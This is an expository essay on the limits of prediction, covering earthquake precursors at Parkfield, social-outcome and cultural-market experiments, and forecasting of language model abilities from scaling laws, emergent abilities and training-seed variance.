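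The strainmeters gave the strictest test. Johnston, Borcherdt and colleagues (2006), in *Continuous borehole strain and pore pressure in the near field*, found no consistent acceleration in the weeks to seconds before the earthquake. In the last seconds the strain was stable to about one part in 100 billion, or ten nanometres in a kilometre of rock. From this they calculated that any final slip at the starting point must have been smaller than a magnitude 2.2 earthquake and confined to a patch less than 30 metres across. By their figures, the *moment* of the whole earthquake (the stiffness of the rock times the area that slipped times the distance it moved) was at least 350,000 times that of any such slip.

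Langbein, Gwyther and colleagues (1999), in *Slip-rate increase at Parkfield in 1993 detected by high-precision EDM*, reported that two of the instrument networks had detected one slower change, a shift in the rate of deformation that began in 1993 and lasted at least five years. Nobody had an established rule for using such a change to predict the date of an earthquake, even if it could look like a warning in hindsight. The earthquake came 11 years after the change began.

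Better data also ruled out two simple ways of predicting an earthquake's date or size. The first assumes that the next earthquake comes once the fault has again built up as much slip as the last one released. Measurements showed that Parkfield had reached that point long before 2004. The second assumes that an earthquake's size depends on the time since the last one, which would have made the 2004 earthquake larger than it was. Harris and Arrowsmith conclude that the data were ample to understand most of what happened in 2004, but that predicting the fine details of future earthquakes remains a challenge.

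### Undetermined size or unmeasured stress

Seven years before the earthquake, Geller, Jackson and colleagues had given a reason in *Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted* to expect no warning. Small earthquakes vastly outnumber large ones, in a mathematical pattern that holds over a very wide range of sizes. Systems that are always close to a cascade, in which one small failure can set off many others, typically produce such patterns. On this view, a large earthquake starts as a small one, and whether it keeps growing depends on a "myriad of fine details" throughout a large volume of rock. Predicting a large earthquake would require knowing all of these details very accurately. Geller and colleagues report the consensus of a 1996 meeting that individual earthquakes are "probably inherently unpredictable".

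The strain measurements fit this account well. If a magnitude 6 earthquake starts from a patch that could equally have produced a magnitude 2, then watching the start more closely won't reveal the final size. However, the measurements only concern the start, and do not show that the rest of the fault was in the same condition as on the many days when a small earthquake stopped. Perhaps someone who knew the stress along the whole 20 km could have predicted that this one would continue. Parkfield also fits the strongest version of the argument slightly less well, because its earthquakes have repeatedly stayed within about the same section and reached about the same size. The structure of the fault seems to limit how far a rupture goes, even if it does not determine when one happens.

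Alternatively, the crucial information may have been several kilometres down, where nobody measured it. Most of the instruments were at or near the surface, and Geller and colleagues themselves list the inaccessibility of the fault zone among the obstacles to prediction. Tremor, a faint, long-lasting vibration, can accompany slow slip deep in a fault. *Possible deep fault slip preceding the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* (2009) reports that in the three months before the earthquake, tremor was more frequent than usual and migrated in one direction. This suggests that the fault was creeping faster about 16 km below the point where the earthquake started, too deep for surface instruments to detect the movement.

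This is modest evidence for limited observation. It came from a search after the event, in records that span only one magnitude 6 earthquake at Parkfield, so a forecaster can't use it to estimate how often the same pattern occurs without an earthquake following. The tremor also showed no obvious short-term signal. A forecaster who had noticed the pattern in August 2004 might have raised her estimate of the chance of an earthquake in the coming months, but she couldn't have predicted the day.

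The Parkfield earthquakes are the nearest thing to a repetition test here, and the intervals between them range from 12 to 38 years. But nobody knows whether the fault started each interval in the same condition, so the variation doesn't show whether earthquakes are inherently unpredictable or just insufficiently observed. Geller and colleagues say that in practice it doesn't matter whether prediction is impossible or just "fiendishly difficult". They recommend estimating the shaking that a region should expect over 30 to 100 years and designing buildings for it. This safety-margin remedy makes sense under either reading for as long as the necessary measurements can't be made.

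### A two-hour signal, or noise

In 2023, the French geophysicists Bletery and Nocquet claimed to have found a warning sign of large earthquakes that earlier studies had missed. *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?* (Bletery and Nocquet, 2024) describes their method and answers their critics. If a fault slips slowly before an earthquake, it should push each nearby GPS station in a predictable direction. The movement is far too small to see at one station, so they combined 3,026 records from the 48 hours before 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more. They first calculated how each station should move if the fault were slipping where the earthquake later began. For every five-minute step, they multiplied this expected movement by the part of the station's actual movement that lay in the same direction, then added up the results, giving noisy stations less weight.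 Random errors should roughly cancel in the sum, while real slip should accumulate.

The sum rose during about the last two hours. The same calculation for 100,000 sets of randomly chosen times produced a comparable rise in only about 0.03% of them.

The geologists Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard soon disputed this. Temblor's *Do earthquakes produce signals before they rupture?* recounts that they repeated the analysis after removing the noise that the stations in a network share, and the two-hour signal disappeared. Their reanalysis had not gone through peer review. Shared noise makes a whole region's stations appear to drift together, so the errors don't cancel and can line up with the expected direction by chance. A few well-recorded earthquakes also dominate the sum, and the signal becomes much weaker without the top three.

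Bletery and Nocquet confirmed that the signal vanishes once shared noise is removed. For 31 of the earthquakes, they could estimate this noise from stations more than 200 km away, and they found that the noise alone produced a similar rise. They argue that the correction may also remove real slip. When they planted an artificial signal in real noise and applied the same correction, the planted signal disappeared too. But the result depended on which stretch of noise they used, and they report that the correction generally made a planted signal easier to see, which seems to favour the critics.

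Other checks gave mixed results. In one, the researchers shuffled the expected movements among the stations that recorded the same earthquake, which should destroy a real signal but not one made of shared noise. About 6.5% of the shuffles gave a rise at least as strong as the original, so on this test chance is a much more credible explanation than the 0.03% figure suggests. But when they added recent earthquakes, bringing the total to 109, their main measure of the signal became stronger. They conclude that slow slip remains plausible but that their tests do not prove it.

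If the signal is real, earthquakes give some warning, but the instruments are too coarse for anyone to use it. That would be clear evidence of limited observation. Even then, Bletery and Nocquet can detect the signal only as an average over many earthquakes, and cannot tell whether it precedes all of them or just some. Researchers also routinely see slow slip that no earthquake follows, so an alarm would need to distinguish it from slow slip that leads to an earthquake.

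### The Fragile Families Challenge

People who try to predict earthquakes have few cases to learn from, while social scientists can test predictions about thousands of people at once. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest held to find out how well the best available methods could predict such outcomes.

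The data came from the Fragile Families study, which has followed children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed the families when the child was born and again around ages 1, 3, 5 and 9. For 4,242 families, these interviews produced nearly 13,000 variables on topics including health, money, schooling and relationships. The contestants had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's "grit" (a measure of perseverance), the household's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the main caregiver had taken part in job training. The organisers gave them the true outcomes for half of the families and kept back others for scoring. 160 teams submitted predictions, many using machine learning.

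The score compared each team's squared errors with those from guessing the average for everyone. A score of 0 means no improvement on that guess, and 1 means perfect prediction. The best scores were about 0.2 for material hardship and for grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 leaves 80% of the squared error, so a typical error is only about 11% smaller (since √0.8 is about 0.89). With a score of 0.05, it is less than 3% smaller.

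The organisers had also prepared a simple regression with four variables. Three described the mother at the child's birth (her race or ethnicity, education and marital status), and the fourth was the outcome at age 9, or a close proxy. The best of the 160 teams did only slightly better. The size of an error depended much more on the family than on the method, so a better algorithm applied to these data would probably have made little difference.

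The contest does not establish that human lives are inherently unpredictable. Contestants had 13,000 variables but outcomes for only about 2,100 families to learn from, or about six times as many variables as families. With so few examples, an algorithm finds many patterns that are accidents of the sample and misses real ones that involve several variables at once. The variables were also limited to what the survey designers had thought to include. A forecaster using only those variables cannot reduce error below some minimum, but that minimum might be lower with different questions.

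To find out what the data had missed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) talked to 40 of the families, as they describe in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They chose some families in which the child's grades had come out close to the prediction and others in which the grades were much better or worse. They combined the interviews with a standard way of splitting a model's expected squared error into two parts:

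$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big]}_{\text{irreducible error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]-\hat f(X))^2\big]}_{\text{learning error}}$$

Here *X* is the recorded data about a family, *Y* is the outcome, and *f̂* is the fitted model. Suppose two children have identical records, but one ends up with a grade average of 2 and the other with 4. The best possible prediction from that record is 3 for both, and its average squared error of 1 is the irreducible error. If the fitted model predicts 2.5, its average squared error is 1.25, and the extra 0.25 is learning error. Data on more families would reduce the learning error but not the irreducible error.

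The "irreducible" error in this formula is irreducible only with these variables, and Lundberg and colleagues trace it to several sources. Some things that mattered happened after the last interview used for prediction, so no survey at age 9 could have recorded them. For example, a parent might die suddenly when the child is 12. Other things already existed at age 9, but no question covered them, or a question covered them too crudely, as when a tick box for "father in contact" is the only record of a complicated relationship. Missing or crude questions are limited observation, and a better survey could reduce the error they cause. Only the later events might reflect inherent unpredictability, and some of those had causes that were visible earlier.

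The interviews show that all these sources of error exist, but they can't show how much each contributes. Forty conversations are too few, and people who already know how a child's life went can usually find something that explains it. Lundberg and colleagues argue that poor predictions should be expected in many tasks like this one, even with large datasets and complex algorithms. That is a reasonable conclusion about surveys of this kind, but it doesn't settle how well life outcomes could be predicted from a very different kind of record.

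### Music Lab: running history eight times

Nobody can raise the same child twice, but an experiment can come close to releasing the same song twice. For *Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website called Music Lab, which offered 48 songs by little-known bands. The 14,341 participants could listen to, rate and download the songs.

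The site randomly assigned each visitor to one of nine groups. In one group, visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the other eight, called "worlds", they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and zero downloads, and visitors could not see the counts from other worlds, so the researchers could compare eight histories of the same market.

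The researchers measured a song's unpredictability as the difference in its share of downloads between two worlds, averaged over all 28 pairs of worlds. Some difference would appear even without social influence, because the worlds contained different people. To estimate how much, they repeatedly split the independent group, whose members did not know what others had chosen, into two random halves and compared each song's share in the two halves.

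The shares varied much more in the worlds with social influence. In the first half of the study, the site displayed the songs in a grid in random order. In the second half, it listed them by number of downloads, which made popularity harder to ignore, and success became more unequal and less predictable. Watts's 2007 article *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?* gives the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th out of 48 in the independent group, first in one of the eight worlds and 40th in another.

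An urn with one red and one blue ball shows how this can happen. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. After a few thousand draws, the share of red balls hardly changes, and anyone who has watched can predict quite well how many of the next thousand draws will be red. But if the process starts again from two balls, the share settles at a different value, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The first few draws have a lasting effect because each draw changes the odds of the next. If the person returned each ball without adding another, about half the draws would be red in every run.

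Listeners have tastes, so the results in Music Lab were less arbitrary than those of the urn. The songs that the independent group judged best rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, so a forecaster could say something useful about both. Almost any result was possible for the songs in between.

The Music Lab result is much stronger evidence of inherent unpredictability than a low score in a prediction contest. After the Fragile Families Challenge, someone could always suggest another variable that might have helped. In Music Lab, every property of a song was the same in all eight worlds, including properties nobody had measured or thought of, so no further study of "Lockdown" could have revealed that it would win in one world and fail in another. The difference had to come from who arrived, in what order, and what they happened to choose. In principle, a forecaster who knew every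 visitor's tastes completely could perhaps have worked it out, but the site assigned visitors to worlds at random, and nobody could have known the order of arrivals beforehand.

The result applies to forecasts made before the first download. Once a world has been running for a while, a forecaster who can see its download counts can predict better, as can someone who has watched the draws from the urn.

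### A ceiling for Twitter posts

Outside an experiment, researchers see only one history, so they have to estimate how else events could have gone. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried this in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, asking how much of the variance in reposts of links on Twitter a model could explain in advance. Their models learned from a very large number of posts, with information about the content, the user who posted it and that user's past success. The best model explained less than half of the variance, and the user's past success accounted for most of what it explained.

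On its own, this result has the same weakness as the Fragile Families result, since the models might have lacked the right variable. Martin and colleagues therefore simulated posts spreading through an artificial network similar to Twitter's, where they knew everything that mattered. They could release the same post from the same user repeatedly, and the variation between these runs set an upper limit on any forecaster's accuracy.

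The ceiling was high only when all posts were about equally contagious and the forecaster knew exactly how contagious they were. It fell substantially if the forecaster's estimate was slightly wrong or the posts varied slightly. Under realistic assumptions, it was close to what the models had achieved on the real data. Limited observation and chance are hard to separate here, because spreading magnifies a small error in measuring a post's appeal into a large error in predicting its reach.

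Martin and colleagues infer that even unlimited data would leave predictions well short of perfect. This is plausible, but it assumes that their simulated network behaves like the real one. Twin experiments with weather models have the same limitation. The Music Lab experiment did not rely on a simulation, because it repeated the process itself with real listeners.

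## GPT-4 and its successors: forecasting a large model from smaller ones

Salganik and colleagues could run their music market eight times because each run was cheap. Training a frontier model costs too much to repeat that often, so developers train a series of small models, measure how performance changes with size, and extrapolate to the large one. OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's results this way before the model was finished, and published a comparison of the forecasts with the actual results when it released GPT-4 in March 2023.

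### The loss forecast

A language model's *loss* on a text is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. With a probability of 0.5 its loss would be 0.69, and with 0.1 it would be 2.30.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast based on the formula

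$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

*L* is the loss and *C* is the *compute*, the amount of calculation used in the training run. The forecaster fits the constants *a*, *b* and *c* to the results of small models. *a* sets the size of the first term, and *b* is negative, so this term shrinks as compute grows. If *b* were −0.1, for example, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the term by about a fifth, and a 10,000-fold increase would cut it by about 60%. *c* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because the next word in a text can't always be predicted with certainty. A formula that relates performance to scale like this is called a *scaling law*.

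OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained by the same method with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any partial results, and tested it on internal code that was not in the training data. OpenAI says the forecast was highly accurate and shows the match in a graph, but gives no figure for the error.

The constant *c* is a floor on the model's error in predicting text, not on a forecaster's error in predicting the model. A forecaster can know very precisely how badly a model will guess the next word. Loss is also unusually easy to forecast because it averages over a huge number of tokens, and OpenAI chose it partly because it is less noisy than other measures. But hardly anyone outside the field cares about loss. People want to know whether the model can write a working program or pass an exam.

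### Coding problems and a reversed trend

OpenAI therefore also forecast results on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. The pass rate on a problem is the share of a model's attempts that work. Across a set *P* of problems, OpenAI found that pass rates roughly followed

$$-\mathbb{E}_P[\ln(\text{pass rate}(C))] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

The left side is the average of −ln(pass rate) over the problems, which is zero if every attempt succeeds. Because α and *k* are positive constants, the average falls towards zero as compute grows. Individual problems followed this trend less closely, and performance on some of them occasionally got worse with scale.

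This time, the small models used at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by how hard smaller models found them, and registered its forecasts before training ended. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than expected.

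The six groups left out the 15 hardest problems because very low pass rates are difficult to measure. If a small model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a researcher who runs 1,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing no success at all, and the formula cannot use a pass rate of zero. OpenAI therefore kept only problems that every model in the comparison had solved at least once. This choice is statistically sensible, but the hardest problems are where a large model is most likely to do something that smaller ones apparently can't. The successful forecast is thus much stronger evidence about improvement in existing abilities than about new ones.

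OpenAI also gave an example of a task that was hard to forecast, Hindsight Neglect. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the model must judge whether a bet was worth taking, given its expected value. Suppose a woman has a 90% chance of winning $10 and a 10% chance of losing $20. The bet is worth $7 on average, so she was right to take it even if she loses. But the model first sees several worked examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. A model that learns from these to judge bets by their results will give the wrong answer if the woman loses.

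Among the smaller models, performance on this task fell as model size increased, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Anyone who extrapolated from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline. Other researchers had recently reported similar reversals, so forecasters had some reason to doubt that the decline would continue, but they had no way to calculate the model size at which it would reverse.

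### The dispute over emergent abilities

A year before, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) had collected dozens of emergent abilities, meaning tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones suddenly did much better. On a test of three-digit addition and similar sums, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, until a model with 13 billion parameters scored well above chance. In Google's LaMDA family, the jump came at 68 billion parameters.

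Expert explanations of why a model fails should be treated with caution. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be to blame, and proposed a different design. Google later trained PaLM, a much larger model of the same general design, and it did better than chance.

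*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many such jumps come from how researchers score answers. Under exact-match scoring, an answer counts only if every token in it is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and the tokens are independent, the chance of a perfect ten-token answer is *p*¹⁰. The exact-match score is then about 0.001 at a per-token accuracy of 0.50, 0.11 at 0.80, 0.35 at 0.90 and 0.60 at 0.95. At 0.50, a test of 100 questions would probably find no correct answers. On a graph, the score stays flat near zero and then rises sharply, even though the models improved steadily. The tokens in a real answer aren't independent, as the paper acknowledges, but the approximation reproduces the shape of the published graphs.

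"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability can result from the scoring method and from too few test questions. It used GPT-3 models of four sizes, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Counting the wrong tokens in the same outputs, instead of requiring an exact match, turned the sudden jump into a smooth improvement. With many more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance under exact-match scoring. This last result is direct evidence of limited observation, since more measurements of the same kind revealed an ability that had seemed absent.

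Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on it appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice grading, which gives full credit if the model rates the right option highest and none otherwise. This percentage would be weaker evidence that the scoring rules produced the jumps if those rules were also the most widely used. For a more direct check, the researchers rescored the LaMDA models' answers to multiple-choice tasks that had shown jumps. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the right answer. They also deliberately created an "emergent" ability by counting an image classifier as correct only if it classified several images in a row correctly.

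Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the argument. For six of the BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss on the right answers was already improving in models whose scores were still near chance. They thought the scoring method only partly explained emergence, because abilities also emerged on classification tasks, where partial credit isn't an issue. More importantly for forecasters, they noted that the improving loss did not indicate the scale at which the score would rise sharply.

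The scoring argument doesn't fully resolve that last point. Someone who needs a working program needs the whole answer to be correct, so exact match may be the right score for her, even if it jumps suddenly. She can forecast it from per-token accuracy, but an error of one percentage point there can throw off her forecast of the score by a factor of nearly three. For a 100-token answer, a per-token accuracy of 0.98 gives an exact-match score of about 0.13, whereas 0.99 gives 0.37. Schaeffer and colleagues have shown that some jumps are forecastable in principle, but the forecast requires very precise measurements.

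### Jumps that survive a change of score

Schaeffer and colleagues say that large language models may still have emergent abilities, and later work found jumps that better scoring does not remove. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested models during training, using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and a similar test called C-Eval. They scored the answers by accuracy, by the probability of the right option and by the Brier score. On all three measures, performance started to improve only once the model's loss fell below a certain threshold.

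*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a clearer example, a retrieval task that requires a minimum number of layers at a given level of difficulty. A network with fewer layers cannot solve the task at that level, whatever scoring rule is used. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that when models were trained to add numbers with different random seeds, their results fell into two clusters, even under a continuous score.

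But a sudden change need not be unpredictable. Someone who knows how many layers the retrieval task requires can predict which networks will fail, just as someone who knows the freezing point of water can predict ice. Likewise, people can use the loss threshold to predict a jump once they know where the threshold is. It is hard to find the threshold using only models that have not reached it, and Du and colleagues found theirs by observing models that crossed it. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under one score and improves smoothly under another. For forecasting, it matters more whether anything measurable in the small models indicates when the jump will come.

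### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast, even though each answer is too short for errors to build up over many tokens. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the difficulty to how models spread probability over the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. If it divides the other 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If a single wrong option gets all 0.6, the model answers incorrectly. Someone who forecast only the right option's probability, even perfectly, could not tell which of these would happen.

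The researchers tested five families of models on twelve well-known tests. At each step in calculating a score, they measured how closely the result for each question tracked training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% after they divided the right answer's probability by the total for all the options. Converting the result into right-or-wrong accuracy weakened the correlation further.

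The Brier score smoothed out LaMDA's jumps in the 2023 study, but it did not restore predictability here. It is continuous, but it also depends on the probabilities given to the wrong options, so a smooth score is not always predictable. Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem either, because a shift in probability from one wrong option to another can change one answer without causing an opposite change on another question.

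All the missing quantities can be measured in small models, so the failure looks like one of limited observation. A forecaster could fit a separate trend to every option of every question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together with compute, which is some encouragement for this approach. But for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by orders of magnitude, and they left open whether anyone could extrapolate such trends accurately.

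### How often a simple trend holds

OpenAI reported forecasts for a few measures it had selected. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed a broader set of results from an earlier study that had tested models of many sizes on 46 tasks. After a simple transformation of the loss, scores followed a straight line on 18 of the tasks (39%). On the other 28, performance fell with scale, changed direction, rose abruptly, was very noisy or had no visible trend.

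This doesn't mean that 61% of abilities are unpredictable, because some of the irregularities depended on the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. Scores on a test of common sense changed direction in one group's results and followed a clean trend in the other's, but the groups had used different models, question formats and numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's results seemed to have no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. The other group's wider range made the trend visible. Lourie and colleagues had to exclude one further task because the testing software contained the wrong answers for it.

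The choice of text for measuring loss mattered too. On one reading-comprehension test, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another. When the researchers measured loss on computer code instead of web text, the order reversed. Lourie and colleagues conclude that forecasters must check a scaling law in their own setting before relying on it. They say their findings apply to current practice, which better measurement and fitting techniques may improve.

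Forecasters usually predict a test score in two steps. They first predict an intermediate quantity, such as the log probability of the right answer, and then convert it into a score. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) instead proposes a formula that predicts the score directly from the training budget, and reports that results on several popular tests follow it. Another version of the formula covers models trained on different amounts of text per weight.

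Developers can also forecast from loss instead of compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of what can be learned about large models from small ones, highlights a finding that loss tracks ability well if the training data stay the same, even when the size and design of the network change. Loss is therefore useful for forecasting a larger model trained on the same data, but less so if the developers also change the data. The review also concludes that carefully chosen scores reduce irregular scaling but don't eliminate it.

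Poor measurement probably explains a large share of the failures, though nobody has reliably estimated how large. Coarse scores, short tests, too narrow a range of models and wrong answer keys all made abilities look less predictable than they were, and researchers have corrected each of these problems at least once. The remaining failures involve trends that reverse and thresholds that lie beyond the largest of the small models used for the forecast. More data from models below a threshold may never reveal it, though a different kind of measurement might.

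### Forecasting without the developer's records

OpenAI had a great advantage over outsiders in forecasting GPT-4, since it could train small models by the same method and knew how much compute the large one would get. *Retrospective on GPT-4 Predictions After the Release of GPT-4*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reviews one outsider's forecast. The forecaster used a prediction of GPT-4's loss to predict a score of 79.4% on MMLU, which would have beaten the previous record of 75.2%. The actual score was 86.4%, so the forecast was right about a new record but predicted less than two-fifths of the improvement. Better information about the training run might have helped, but the error could also have come from the step that turns loss into a test score.

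Outsiders are no better placed to forecast more recent models. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited the public evidence on 62 AI systems up to August 2026, aiming to relate training compute to *time horizon*, a measure from the testing organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Only seven of the 62 systems had public figures for both. The developers of all 26 systems that METR had measured kept the weights private, and most such developers do not disclose compute. No compute estimate was available for any of the sample's private systems released in 2026.

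This is a clear case of limited observation, because the developers know how much compute they used. Costa acknowledges that their private records may contain much more data than the public ones. His audit is a single-author preprint and covers only a selection of models, so the proportions may not hold for all frontier models.

Costa found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his record, or 73%, came from METR's time-horizon programme. These results share tasks and methods, so they may also share errors and are not 52 independent checks. METR has also revised its test. For the seven models measured with both versions, a doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to a roughly 2.3-fold increase on the new one. An analyst who joins the two sets of results into one trend may mistake the change in the test for faster progress. Costa estimates that researchers would need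 to run about 31 models through both versions to reliably detect a distortion half as large.

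## Training the same model many times: different seeds, different abilities

Most scaling curves, including those in the dispute over emergent abilities, have one training run at each size. Any two models on such a curve differ in their random starting weights as well as their size, and the curve doesn't show how much of the difference in performance comes from each. Giving both models the same seed doesn't help, because one seed produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes.

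*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes how its researchers had been comparing fine-tuning methods by single runs on a test of 1,000 questions. On a test of that size, the chance selection of questions gives a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. When the researchers repeated one method with new seeds, the variation between runs was roughly twice as large. They concluded that they had been reporting differences too small for their comparisons to detect.

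Repeating a training run with new seeds applies the repetition test to AI, much as Music Lab applied it to a market for songs by using eight worlds.

### A success cluster and a failure cluster

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small networks of various sizes on two tasks. In the counting task (250 seeds per size), a network receives two numbers and must write out every number from one to the other. It trains on sequences of up to 30 numbers and then has to produce sequences of 60. In the addition task (200 seeds per size), it trains on numbers of up to 35 digits and then has to add numbers of 40 digits. The longer tests show whether a network has learned a general procedure or only something that works at familiar lengths.

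At many sizes, the networks fell into two clusters, one with high scores on the longer tests and one with low scores. As the networks grew, the share in the high-scoring cluster rose fairly gradually, but the most common score jumped once successes outnumbered failures. A researcher who trains one network per size will usually get a score near the most common one, and so will see a jump. In the counting exercise, with the same data and settings, one seed produced a sharp jump between two sizes and another produced a nearly straight line.

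There was also a real threshold, but at a smaller size than the jump. No network succeeded at addition at the smallest sizes. The first highly successful runs appeared suddenly, at three layers when the researchers varied depth and at two *attention heads* per layer (the components that combine information from earlier tokens) when they varied width. Zhao and colleagues interpret this threshold as the minimum capacity the task requires, although most networks just above it still failed.

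On the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose again as the networks became wider. The average among successful runs improved throughout, so the dip came from a lower chance that a run would succeed. Nobody knows whether GPT-4's reversed trend on Hindsight Neglect has a similar cause, because the published comparison does not include repeated runs.

### Why continuous scoring does not merge the clusters

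Exact-match scoring could have produced the two clusters, because it can give very different scores to networks that differ only slightly. Zhao and colleagues therefore also scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, which has no pass mark. If the networks had formed one spread-out group, these scores should have had a single peak, but they still had two at the sizes where accuracy had split. The worst token is a severe standard, which the researchers chose because errors are rare enough to disappear in an average. Even so, the result suggests that each network either learned the general procedure or did not.

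For a more realistic test, the researchers used Qwen2.5-0.5B, an openly available model with about half a billion weights, because training language models from scratch hundreds of times would have cost too much. They replaced the weights of its last attention layer and its output layer with random numbers, then trained the whole model again on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each proportion of MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the text, most of the models scored near zero. At 10%, the models split into two clusters, one scoring near zero and the other at or above 25%, the score for random guessing. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or better.

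A score near zero on a four-option test means that a model isn't giving valid answers. The seed therefore mostly determined whether a model relearned the answer format, rather than whether it knew chemistry. The experiment also randomised only part of a trained model. But it shows the same split in a real language model, and the split again remained under a continuous score. In a statistical test at the 10% mixture, the chance of such a pattern was less than one in a thousand if the models formed a single group.

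The distribution of the models' losses on the training text had a single smooth peak, so a developer who watched only the loss would have seen no sign of the split. Loss also varied little between seeds in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), with a standard deviation of only about 0.008 for a model with 300 million weights. This helps explain how OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's loss from single runs, and why the same success doesn't carry over to every ability.

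### A threshold that is partly luck

Suppose a model has a 0.1 chance of learning some ability at the smallest of four sizes, then 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 at the larger ones. A researcher trains one model of each size. The chance that the two smaller models fail and the two larger ones succeed is

$$0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.9 \approx 0.34$$

She would probably report that the ability emerges at the third size. But there is a 23% chance that only the largest model succeeds, and a 15% chance that only the smallest fails, so another researcher repeating the work could easily report a different threshold. There is also a 25% chance that some model succeeds and a larger one fails, which would look as if the ability appears and then disappears as size increases. The chance of success rises steadily with size in every case, and where the threshold appears is partly luck.

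This complicates both positions in the scoring dispute. A smoother score does not make the result of a single run predictable here, although Schaeffer and colleagues were right that scoring rules create some jumps. Wei and colleagues were right that some jumps are real, but the model size at which an ability appears in a series of single runs can depend on the seed, so a smaller model might have had the ability with another one.

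Zhao and colleagues recommend forecasting both the chance that a run succeeds and how well a successful run performs. Both tend to change gradually, so a forecaster might extrapolate them from small models. But knowing the exact chance of success may not help much in predicting a particular run. If the chance is 0.6, the error floor, calculated as for the biased coin, is 0.24, barely below the 0.25 error from always forecasting 50%. If the chance is 0.9, the floor falls to 0.09. The floor is therefore highest around the threshold, where people most want a forecast.

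Developers cannot feasibly check such a forecast at full size either. Estimating a probability near 0.5 to within 0.1, at 95% confidence, takes about 100 training runs. With ten runs the margin is about 0.3, and nobody trains even ten copies of a frontier model to find out whether the first was typical.

The result of a single run near a threshold is inherently unpredictable by the definition used here, at least for now. A developer can know the seed beforehand, unlike the order of visitors to Music Lab, but the only known way to find out what a seed leads to is to train the model.

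### Abilities that arrive at random times

A run that eventually succeeds can do so early or late. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended Pythia, a family of open language models with copies saved at 154 points in training. It added nine more runs with different seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, bringing the total to 50.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, searched these saved copies to find when each run acquired certain simple abilities. In one task, the model sees a string followed by the same string without its last token, and must supply that token. At the smaller sizes, some seeds never produced a model that could do this. At 160 and 410 million weights, all ten seeds did, but at widely varying points in training. Larger models acquired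 the ability earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the right token stayed very small and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next.

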